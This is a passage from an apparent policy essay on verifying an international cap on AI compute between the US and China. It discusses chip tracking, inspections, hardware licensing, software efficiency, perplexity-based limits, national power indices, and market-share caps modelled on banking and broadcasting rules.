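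The US Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks for exported chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia staff privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation. It already sells a monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, that shows customers how their chips are performing at different sites.

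Location checks matter more for export controls than for a cap. Moving a chip from Beijing to Shanghai does not change China's total, and location checks miss chips that nobody registered.

### Counting racks and watching the exits

On-site inspection needs no new technology. Inspectors visit a declared data centre, count the chips and compare their identifiers with the registry. Between visits, cameras and guards at the exits detect whether anyone has moved equipment. American and Soviet inspectors monitored factory gates in a similar way under arms treaties. Scher and Thiergart estimate that counting could begin within a year and continuous monitoring of exits within two.

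Inspectors can test a declaration by opening a random sample of racks. Suppose that 1 per cent of the declared racks hold more chips, or faster ones, than the declaration states. The probability that n random checks all miss these racks is about 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5 per cent at n = 299. About 300 checks will therefore find at least one false rack with 95 per cent probability. The number of checks needed is nearly the same whether the state has 10,000 racks or a million.

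Larger frauds are easier to catch. A state that has declared exactly what the cap allows could exceed it by 10 per cent by putting twice the declared compute into a tenth of its racks, but inspectors would probably catch this with 29 checks. They have to choose the racks themselves and arrive before anyone can swap the hardware. If they recognise a false rack only half the time, they need twice as many checks, about 600 instead of 300. They also have to choose from the racks at all the sites, since 300 checks at three data centres that match their declarations would not detect fraud at a fourth.

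Random checks cannot find a site that is missing from the state's declaration, because inspectors choose which racks to check from the declared sites. If a state truthfully declares 10,000 racks and hides another 5,000, inspectors could open all 10,000 and find nothing wrong.

Inspectors also need to witness the destruction of scrapped chips. Otherwise, a state could report 50,000 old chips as destroyed, move them to a hidden site and buy 50,000 new ones within the cap. Baker and colleagues therefore propose tracking the sampled chips until they are destroyed. Watching chips being shredded reveals almost no secrets, but inspectors must be able to confirm that they are the chips in the registry, and ordinary serial numbers are too easy to fake.

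### Looking for undeclared sites

The hardest step is searching for undeclared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how the visible signs of a data centre fade as it gets smaller.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Visible signs |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers on an unusually small building |
| 1,000 | about 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
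| 100 | about 0.1 megawatts | Almost none, since everything fits in a 12-metre container |

Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one beside a small building stands out. A program for classifying satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

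The threshold also holds only if nobody is trying to hide sites. They conclude that inspectors could not rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. A state could disguise the cooling equipment or generate its own power. Scher and Thiergart note that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, while the reactors on American naval vessels produce from tens to a few hundred megawatts.

A cap on holdings also covers chips in storage, which are harder to detect than chips in use because they draw no electricity and give off no heat. The surveys do not discuss this problem. Ten thousand H100s in their servers would fit in a handful of shipping containers. Their owner would still need a powered building to use them, and inspectors might notice it, but by then some of the warning time would be gone.

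Baker and colleagues have more confidence in human sources. They would protect and reward whistleblowers, interview staff and use ordinary espionage. Hundreds of people contribute to a leading AI model (OpenAI credited 287 for GPT-4, and Google 1,254 for Gemini), and any of them might reveal a violation. But buying chips and locking them away takes far fewer people than building a model, so this protection is probably weaker for a cap on a state's stock of chips.

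The surveys largely agree that physical searches are unreliable, but they differ on how much verification depends on them. Koopmanschap and Barten hold that whether verification succeeds depends on the search for hidden capacity. Baker and colleagues treat inspections of suspect sites as a supplement, and believe that tracking chips and questioning people could also reveal hidden capacity. Scher and Thiergart would also focus on chips rather than buildings.

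Tracking can reveal new chips that a state fails to declare. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if tracking works, inspectors need to search for hidden sites only when a country joins the agreement. Tracking may still miss chips made before registration began, and these stay a large share of the total if the cap stops growth. Under a cap of two million chips, half a million undeclared older chips would equal a quarter of the cap until they wore out.

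### Counting chips or checking what they do

Baker and colleagues divide the verification of rules on AI use into four tasks: confirming that the declared work took place, that it was permitted, that the declared chips did no other large-scale work, and that no large cluster is missing from the declarations. Verifying a cap on total stock requires only the last of these and an accurate count. This means inspectors never have to see a model, its training data or its code, which are the secrets AI companies and governments most want to protect.

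Verifying rules on use requires some way to check work that states keep secret. One method is to repeat part of a declared training run in a data centre that both sides trust, and to report only whether the results match, though Scher and Thiergart call such a facility "a tall order". Another is to infer what a chip is doing from its power use, but a well-funded state might disguise training as ordinary service to users. A cap avoids these problems because it counts every chip, whether or not the chip is in use.

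However, a cap requires a more complete list of chips than a ban on listed acts does. Baker and colleagues look for activities that occupy thousands of chips for months, and they deliberately ignore smaller ones. A cap has to cover small stocks too, because they add to the total. Suppose a state has declared two million H100s, the most its cap allows, and wants to hide 200,000 more. It could put them in 20 sites of 10,000, which satellites might find, or in 2,000 containers of 100, which satellites would miss. Either way, it would exceed the cap by 10 per cent.

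Small omissions also matter less under a cap, because the harm from an omission is roughly proportional to its size. Twenty thousand hidden H100s would put a state only 1 per cent over the same cap. Running at half their peak speed, those chips could finish a training run of 10²⁴ operations, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, in about 28 hours. Inspectors enforcing a ban on training would therefore have to find the site holding them, but inspectors enforcing a cap could miss it and several others like it without much effect on the balance between the two states.

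### When inspection reveals too much

States rarely accept the inspections that would make arms control work. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but that the same information may help a rival attack or outcompete it. If no level of monitoring is both informative enough and safe enough, the two sides will not reach a deal, even one that would leave both better off.

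The model has one state that might arm and a rival that might respond with war or an arms race. Under a deal, the rival rewards the state for not arming. In a simplified version with invented numbers, secret arming costs 0.5 per period and has a 10 per cent chance of success, which is worth 30. The expected gain from cheating is 0.1 × 30 − 0.5 = 2.5. The reward for compliance is worth 5, and the state loses it if the rival detects the attempt or if the attempt succeeds and becomes obvious. If τ is the chance of detecting an attempt that has not yet succeeded, the expected loss is 5 × (0.1 + 0.9τ). Cheating is no longer worthwhile once τ reaches about 0.44.

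Suppose spies would detect cheating 20 per cent of the time and inspectors would raise this to 60 per cent, which makes the deal possible. But if what the inspectors learn also makes an attack worth 2 more to the rival, the rival will honour the deal only if it keeps 2 more for itself. That leaves a reward of 3, so the chance of detection, τ, must now reach about 0.81, and 60 per cent is no longer enough. More intrusive inspections might make an attack even more attractive.

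Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three different settings. Iraq obstructed inspectors after the Gulf War because it believed the United States would use their findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period limited large warships, which spies could count without inspections. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

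A large AI data centre is already visible to satellites, so declaring its address reveals little. Letting inspectors inside is riskier. They could try to recruit the staff, and they could see where the power lines, cooling pumps and backup generators are, which would help a saboteur. An accurate count of chips can also be dangerous to the weaker side. If China turned out to have fewer chips than Washington feared, American officials might relax, or they might conclude that it was time to press their advantage.

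Inspectors could verify a cap with much less access than they would need to verify a rule on use. They could count equipment at the doors, point cameras only at the racks and report totals instead of floor plans. Scher and Thiergart also advise governments to keep AI data centres out of sensitive military facilities. Searching for hidden sites puts more military secrets at risk, because inspectors allowed into any suspicious building on short notice could enter a missile factory. But if a state's military sites are exempt, they become the best place to hide chips.

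AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors work beside laboratory and data centre staff, as they do in nuclear power and banking, and argues that unapproved training runs would then be very hard to conceal. That may be true at sites the inspectors can enter. Jane Vaynman's 2026 book on arms control argues that uncertainty from domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make states that expect deception willing to risk intensive verification.

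### Chips that enforce the cap

Engineers hope to replace some of this access with hardware. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, is a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure. It could report the chip's location, monitor its work or control which other chips it communicates with. The processor could also destroy the chip if someone forced the enclosure open.

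Licensing would be the most useful function for a cap. Each chip would stop working unless it regularly received a new digital licence, and a joint body would issue only as many licences as the cap allowed. Hidden chips that carried the device would stop working when their licences ran out, which would remove much of the need to search for undeclared sites. Someone would still have to find older chips to fit them with the device.

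Scher and Thiergart estimate that this is far behind simpler methods. Their estimates assume political will on the scale of the American response to the September 11 attacks, and the two say they have low confidence in most of the estimates.

| Measure | Technical feasibility | Time to design and deploy |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of chips and their locations | High | under 1 year |
| Counting chips at declared sites | High | under 1 year |
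| Continuous monitoring of exits | High | under 2 years |
| Location checks by response time | High | 2–4 years |
| Full FlexHEG | Medium | 2–5 years |

A simpler version, fitted beside existing chips, might take one or two years to develop and another year to manufacture and install. Baker and colleagues worry more about security. They cite a graduate student who broke a certified Intel security module in 2020, and note that leading AI chips lack a separate module for security functions. This is partly why they see advantages in external devices that both sides can inspect. Fixing a flaw in the AI chips themselves could mean replacing them, and 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

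Research spending has been tiny by comparison. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs) in 2024, and another $2 million to $10 million announced for hardware mechanisms in 2025. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that experts disagree about whether rival states could ever rely on such hardware. Optimists expect production at scale after two years and tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists think it is impossible.

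A licensing body would also have the dangerous power to shut down a country's AI by refusing to renew its chip licences. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action. They also describe a milder arrangement in which a state licenses its own chips and its rival can only monitor the licensing. That would suit a cap well, because the rival mainly needs to know how many licences are in force.

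### China's objections to chip tracking

China's public statements have so far been about tracking imposed by the United States, not a registry that would cover both countries. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 chip contained back doors, after American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia said its chips had none. A year later Beijing condemned three chip-control measures proposed for the annual American defence bill (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The measures appear to include the Chip Security Act.

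China's foreign ministry objected again in November 2026, when Washington tightened the rules on chip shipments to companies in Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the new rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction" (蔺, 2026, *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'*). That complaint would have less force against a registry that also listed American chips and admitted Chinese inspectors to American data centres. The suspicion of back doors would be harder to remove, since many of the chips in China would still come from an American company.

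## How well compute stands for power

Suppose that inspectors could count every chip and that both states kept their cap exactly. The cap would still be worth little if one state could pull far ahead with the chips it was allowed. A rival worries about chips because they produce capable AI models, which a government can turn into wealth and military strength, but other things matter at each step. A rough formula for the first step is

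A_i = C_i × e_i × f_i

where C_i is state i's compute, e_i is the efficiency of its software, f_i is the fraction of its compute that goes to its leading AI project, and A_i is the effective compute behind that project. A compute cap limits only C_i. If two states each hold two million H100-equivalents, but one has software twice as efficient and gives its leading project three times as large a fraction, that project has six times the effective compute of its rival.

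### Three months behind with far fewer chips

Chinese models are much closer to American ones than the two countries' chip stocks would suggest. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with the closed models that companies sell access to. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scoring 337 on an index of test results. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and its successor had since reached 368.

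If capability depended only on a country's total chips, China would trail the United States by about 26 months, given an American lead of 7.2 to one and current growth. A lag of 93 days would fit a lead of only about 1.3 to one.

Other measures give longer lags, though none close to two years. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) puts the lag at 4.4 months, using data from METR, which evaluates AI systems, on the length of tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones, so public scores may make open models look more capable than they are.

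The true gap between the United States and China could be even wider because American laboratories have stronger unreleased models, or narrower if China is hiding its best work. According to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, the United States may not discover major Chinese advances until one or two years after they happen.

The link between compute and capability is also loose for individual models. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 after training it with about 5.8 × 10^24 operations. It scores 148 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Grok 4, which the American company xAI released six months earlier, scores 147, and its training took an estimated 5 × 10^26 operations, 86 times as many. Epoch AI marks the Grok 4 estimate as speculative, but even if it were ten times too high, Grok 4 would still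 have taken almost nine times as many operations as Kimi K2.5.

Following probably takes less compute than leading. A laboratory that is a few months behind can use published methods, skip experiments that failed elsewhere and train its models on the leader's outputs. China's short lag therefore doesn't show that it could take the lead with the chips it has, or that it would keep up if American laboratories stopped releasing their models.

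### One big cluster or many small ones

A laboratory trains a model on the chips it can bring together, and most of a country's chips are used for other work. CSIS therefore argues that national totals matter less than whether China can concentrate enough compute for at least one laboratory to match the American ones. It judged that China could already match the clusters of about 100,000 chips used for the largest American training runs at the time, and could possibly keep pace as those clusters grew to 300,000 or 500,000.

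The clusters have since grown past that. According to Epoch AI, the largest American data centre now holds roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. To match it, China would have had to put about 60 per cent of its estimated AI compute at the end of 2025 in one place. A country's total compute begins to matter again as the leading projects grow, and CSIS expects a single frontier model to need millions of chips by 2030.

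A cap would give states more reason to concentrate their chips on a single training run. Suppose two states each hold the permitted two million H100-equivalents and want to complete a training run of 10^27 operations at half of peak speed. A state that devotes a tenth of its chips to the run needs 116 days, while one that devotes 60 per cent needs 19. Also capping the size of the largest cluster would narrow that difference only if training had to happen in one place, and CSIS mentions reports that Chinese developers already train models across several data centres.

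A state's total compute is a much better guide to how much work its AI can do than to how good its best model is. Every running copy of a model needs chips, so a cap on total compute limits that work fairly directly.

### How fast software erodes a fixed cap

Developers keep finding ways to get more out of each chip. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) describes an access effect, where more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance, and a performance effect, where a developer with a fixed budget can reach a higher level. Under a compute cap, the performance effect lets both states keep building better models without breaking the rule.

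Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, estimated these gains by training small models on combinations of training methods and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, then testing them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the six years, and better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains are independent, together they made training about 44 times as efficient, or 1.88 times a year.

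At that rate, C chips could do after t years what would have taken C × 1.88^t chips at the start. Two million H100-equivalents would do the work of 3.8 million after one year and 13.3 million after three. A cap set at half the danger level would have no margin left after about 13 months, even if neither side bought a chip. To keep effective compute constant, the parties would have to cut the cap by 47 per cent every year, much faster than chips wear out.

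Software gains would also shorten the time between a state breaching the cap and reaching the danger level. If a state doubled its chips every 12 months while its software improved 1.88-fold a year, a cap set at half the danger level would give just over six months of warning instead of a year.

The estimate may well be too low for the largest projects. Patel and Han's experiments used at most 10^19 operations each, and training Kimi K2.5 took over half a million times as many. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many improvements help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. Patel and Han also measured only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and not the later stages that make it useful.

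Comparing an older model with a newer one gives a rough check on how well compute tracks power. Epoch AI lists DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, at a fifth of the training compute of GPT-4 from March 2023, yet it scores 20 points higher. Just matching GPT-4 with a fifth of the compute would have required training efficiency to improve 1.8-fold a year, so the actual improvement was larger.

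A cap could slow these improvements, because researchers need chips for their experiments and could not find methods that help only in runs larger than the cap allows. No one has measured how much it would slow them. But developers who could no longer buy chips would have more reason to make their software more efficient.

Software progress partly explains why China's lag is short. If both countries' software improves 1.88-fold a year while their chips grow 2.5-fold, the predicted lag falls from 26 months to about 15, which is still about five times the lag Raschka found. Software gains that both sides share leave the ratio of their effective compute unchanged, so a ratio cap would handle them better than an absolute cap. A ratio cap would not protect against a breakthrough that one side kept secret.

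### From good models to national strength

The link between models and power is harder to measure, and most claims about it are inferences. A country benefits economically from a model only when its firms use it, which takes electricity, machinery and often a new way of organising the work. American factories took about four decades after the first power stations to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners had to rebuild the factories around the new machines. Two countries with equal compute could likewise grow at quite different rates if their firms take different amounts of time to put models to use.

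Armies with equal equipment can also differ in power. In 1940 Germany defeated France in six weeks, although France and its allies had at least as many tanks. German commanders concentrated their tanks and coordinated them by radio.

Some dangerous systems need very little compute. Pilz and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 operations to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took in the same year. They think similar tools could help someone design biological weapons. Sixteen H100s at half of peak speed would complete that many operations in about three and a half hours, so no cap on a state's total compute would affect such a project.

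The value of a lead also varies with the task. Pilz and colleagues write that a slight advantage in performance can bring a disproportionate reward in a contest where one side gains only at the other's expense. Cyberattack and defence may work this way, and a three-month lead there could be decisive. In other tasks, improving a model eventually stops making it more useful, and the laggard catches up. The same ratio of chips could therefore give a large military advantage in one field and none in another.

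### Capping capability instead

If chips are a loose proxy for capability, the parties could try to cap the models' capability directly. OpenAI has proposed a measure for this, though it was meant for limits among companies rather than states. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen.

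A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If p_i is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next at position i, then over N tokens

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p_i

and perplexity is e raised to that power. Suppose the model gave the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The average of −ln p is 1.39, so the perplexity is 4. On average the model was as uncertain as someone guessing among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and researchers also call the log-perplexity the pretraining loss.

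*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on OpenAI's test data and GPT-4 about 0.91, and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the post's proposal for "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would not cross until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

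On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for laboratories to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported. They want laboratories to raise that limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate.

The proposal came when models' log-perplexity was falling unusually fast. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), used OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all tested on code from the company's own codebase. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the older rate but less than five months at the newer one, which would give governments very little time to negotiate a limit.

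The jump may partly reflect OpenAI's own history. A LessWrong comment, *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), suggests that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. General capability indices show no such break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers.

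### What perplexity leaves out

Perplexity does not measure what a model learns after pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki by publishing the company's loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, partly because it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good results on tasks such as writing code.

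That stage can make a large difference. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.2 scores about 28 points higher than the first version of GPT-4. A perplexity cap set in 2023 would have stopped very little of that progress.

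A limit on loss would also give laboratories more reason to rely on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Lorica reports that Anthropic made this objection and added that developers could use the delay to find better training methods. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) warn that these methods could leak or be stolen before they are used. A company that broke the limit could also apply them all at once and quickly catch up with the earlier trend. They still support the proposal because even a temporary delay is useful and developers could add other limits later.

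Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much a cap could slow progress. Ivanov used perplexity and release date to predict the scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released over 18 months, on Epoch AI's index. Among models with equal perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open-weight models overall. If the pattern held under a cap, progress would continue at 52 per cent of its former speed, with a 95 per cent range of 35 to 75. Ivanov is unsure whether the pattern would hold for closed models, or for developers who had no other way to improve their models.

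Halving the speed may be worthwhile, and a perplexity limit would also cover gains that a compute cap misses. A better pretraining method lowers perplexity even if the number of chips stays the same. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, considers perplexity a much better basis for limits than compute alone, since much of the recent acceleration appears to come from using chips more efficiently. But a perplexity limit doesn't restrict how many copies of a model a state runs, so a treaty against domination would need a compute cap as well.

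### Checking a model the rival cannot see

A state would find it much harder to verify a perplexity score than to count chips. One problem is that the score depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two equally good models predict the same 1,000-character text with a total loss of 190. If one divides the text into 250 tokens, its log-perplexity is 0.76. If the other uses 300 shorter tokens, its score is 0.63, although it predicts the text no better. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would appear closer to a per-token limit. Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead solves this problem, giving both models a score of 0.19.

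Deliberate distortion is a more serious problem. Larsen and colleagues point out that a model trained never to write the letter Z would have infinite perplexity and could still be extremely capable. A developer could also use a milder trick, making a model give half its probability at every step to a meaningless token that never occurs in real text. Every other probability would halve, which adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the log-perplexity. A model at 0.76 would then score 1.45, far worse than GPT-3.5, and its owner could recover the original by blocking the token.

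An inspector would spot that trick quickly, but catching subtler ones would require auditors to read the training code and data, which inspectors counting chips never need to see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much even a willing company may restrict what evaluators publish. Anthropic let METR examine how much AI was speeding up its research, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. A Chinese inspector in an American laboratory, or an American in a Chinese one, could expect much less openness.

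Even a perfect test of one model would not show that a state had no better one. The state could submit last year's system for inspection and keep this year's in a military data centre. To rule that out, a rival state would have to find every site where a large training run could take place, which again means tracking chips.

At present, China would also start out knowing much less about American models than the United States knows about Chinese ones. Ivanov could calculate perplexities for open-weight models because their developers had published the weights, and many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. China has no such access to the leading American models. It can test the finished products through the companies' paid services, but a perplexity limit would apply to the base models.

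### A treaty that names power itself

Negotiators could drop proxies such as compute and agree that neither state may become more powerful than the other. They would then need an index of national power, and two well-known indexes differ on which country is ahead.

The Composite Index of National Capability, which political scientists have used since the 1960s, averages a state's shares of world population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending. China has ranked first on it since the 1990s. China makes more than half of the world's steel, for example, while the United States makes about 4 per cent.

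The political scientist Michael Beckley argued in *The Power of Nations* (2018) that totals such as GDP count a country's resources without subtracting what it must spend to feed, govern and protect its own people. China's economy was larger than Britain's for much of the nineteenth century, yet Britain won the Opium Wars because most Chinese output went on subsistence. Beckley measures what remains after these expenses, and suggests approximating it by multiplying GDP by GDP per person.

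At market exchange rates, GDP multiplied by GDP per person is about ten times as large for the United States as for China. In rounded 2025 figures, the United States has a GDP of about $30 trillion and 340 million people, while China has a GDP of about $19 trillion and 1.4 billion people. Adjusting for lower prices in China raises its GDP to about $40 trillion and shrinks the American lead to about 2.3 to one.

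Under a rule of equal power, China would be in breach on the older Composite Index and the United States on Beckley's. Each government would prefer the index that put its rival in breach. A larger population raises a state's score on the Composite Index, but Beckley's formula equals GDP squared divided by population, so 10 per cent more people with no more output lowers the score by about 9 per cent.

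Neither index would give much warning about AI. A new data centre affects the Composite Index mainly through the electricity it uses, while Beckley's measure rises only after AI has increased national output. By then, a state could already have the systems its rival feared. A limit on power would also be strange to enforce, because a government that exceeded it would have to shrink its economy or its army, whereas it could comply with a limit on chips by switching some off.

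## Caps on market share and control of infrastructure

A state's stock of chips is a rough measure of its power, and rivals would struggle to agree on an index of power. A treaty could instead limit a state's share of the world's AI business, or how much of other countries' infrastructure it can switch off. Many governments fear depending on a foreign supplier that may refuse to serve them, and both measures track that dependence more closely than a stock of chips does. The closest precedents are laws that limit shares of bank deposits, television audiences and seabed mining, so any lessons for AI have to be inferred.

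### Which market, and measured how

"The AI market" could mean sales of chips, rental of cloud computing, paid access to models, or finished services such as chatbots. Adding these together would count the same money several times. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. When a customer pays Anthropic, part of the money goes to Amazon or Google for computing, and they spend part of that on chips. Sales figures also leave out the computing that companies do for themselves. Meta is one of the five largest owners of AI chips, but it had no cloud division in early 2026, so its chips would have added nothing to America's share of the cloud market.

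Competition authorities define a market by asking what buyers could switch to. In the usual test, they ask whether a company that sold all of a product could profitably raise its price by about 5 per cent. If so many buyers would switch to something else that the increase would be unprofitable, the market is wider than that product. A treaty against domination would instead need to test whether buyers could replace a state's products in time if it stopped selling them. A person can change chatbots in minutes, but a country that loses its supplier of advanced chips may need years to find another.

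A state's market share depends as much on the unit used to measure it as on which market is measured. In the invented example below, an American company charges $10 per million tokens and a Chinese company charges $1. A second Chinese developer gives away its model's weights, and companies elsewhere run the model on their own machines.

| Monthly figures | Revenue | Tokens | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
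| American paid service | $1,000 million | 100 trillion | 300 million |
| Chinese paid service | $100 million | 100 trillion | 200 million |
| Chinese open-weight model | nothing | 200 trillion | 100 million |
| American share | 91 per cent | 25 per cent | 50 per cent |

The United States would breach a 60 per cent cap on share of revenue, while China would breach the same cap on share of tokens. Use of one country's open-weight model can also raise another country's share of revenue. If American cloud companies hosted the free Chinese model and charged 50 cents per million tokens, they would earn another $100 million, and America's share of revenue would rise to 92 per cent.

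Counting usage would in principle cover free models, but nobody can count the tokens that a model produces on private machines. Counting downloads is a poor substitute because one copy may serve a single hobbyist or a million customers. The developer cannot take back a downloaded model, so the developer's country gains no power to cut users off, though it may gain influence if the model reflects official views or contains hidden flaws.

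### An index of concentration

Regulators often summarise market shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of every seller's percentage share:

HHI = Σ s_i²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding the squares of companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split equally among ten companies scores 1,000. A merger between companies with shares of a and b per cent raises the index by 2ab, so combining shares of 20 and 10 per cent adds 400 points. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

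Five American companies held 71 per cent of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had about a quarter. If the other four split the remaining 46 points equally, the five companies add 625 + 4 × 132, or about 1,150, to the index, and smaller owners add little. That market is not highly concentrated by the American standard. But if all five count as one American holder, they add 71², which is more than 5,000. Counting companies as part of their state rather than separately therefore changes the result far more than any refinement of the index would.

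The HHI would make a poor cap between rivals. A market split equally between two states scores 5,000, while a market in which one state holds 70 per cent and thirty others hold 1 per cent each scores 4,930. The second market therefore counts as slightly less concentrated, even though one state dominates it. A limit on the largest single share would be simpler and would more directly address what the parties want to prevent.

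### Bank deposits

Since 1994, the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking* has barred regulators from approving a merger between banks from different states if the resulting bank and its affiliates would control more than 10 per cent of the deposits in the country's insured institutions. Katie Cox, a former Federal Reserve official, says in *Lawmakers ask how big is too big for US banks* (2023) that nobody did any empirical work to justify the figure, and that no bank had even 5 per cent when it was set.

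The clause limits only mergers, so a bank may exceed 10 per cent by attracting customers. The Congressional Research Service (2021) found that the cap appeared to constrain JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America, and that the largest banks had instead grown internally since the 2007–2009 financial crisis. By early 2023 JPMorgan held $1.95 trillion of the country's $17.45 trillion in deposits, or 11.2 per cent, according to *JP Morgan heading for highest ever share of US deposits*. It was then able to buy First Republic because the law exempts purchases of failing banks. *Letter to Shareholders* (Lake, 2026) reports that JPMorgan has 11.1 per cent of retail deposits, a different measure from the statute's, and a target of 15 per cent. The bank has opened more than 1,000 branches since 2018.

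A similar clause in an AI treaty would stop a state's companies from buying foreign rivals but let them build as many data centres as they liked. Since AI companies expand mainly by building, it would restrain them even less than it has restrained banks. The exemption for failing banks also let the country's largest bank grow further during a crisis, and governments would want a similar exemption for AI companies, perhaps to save one that much of the economy relied on.

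### Television audiences

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, long limited how much of the country one owner's stations could reach. The FCC's *Amendment of Section 73.3555(e) of the Commission's Rules* (2026) quotes the limit as an "aggregate national audience reach" of 39 per cent. Reach meant the share of the country's television households that were in the stations' local markets. A station that hardly anyone watched therefore counted as much toward the cap as a popular one in the same city.

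A counting rule weakened the FCC's cap on national television ownership. In 1985 the FCC began to count only half the households reached by stations on ultra-high-frequency (UHF) channels, whose analogue signals had a shorter range than others. When stations finished switching to digital broadcasting in 2009, UHF became the better band, and more than 200 stations moved to it. The 50 per cent discount remained, so a company that owned only UHF stations could reach 78 per cent of households under a 39 per cent cap. The FCC abolished the discount because it no longer had a technical basis (Federal Register, 2016), then restored it a year later (*National Television Multiple Ownership Rule*, 2017).

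Even a doubled cap became too low for the industry. According to the broadcasting newsletter Antenna (2026), the broadcaster Nexstar needed a waiver to buy its competitor Tegna because the purchase would give it a reach of 54.5 per cent after the discount. On 6 August 2026 the FCC voted two to one to repeal the cap and judge each deal separately. The FCC (2026) argued that broadcasters have to compete with streaming services, which face no such limit.

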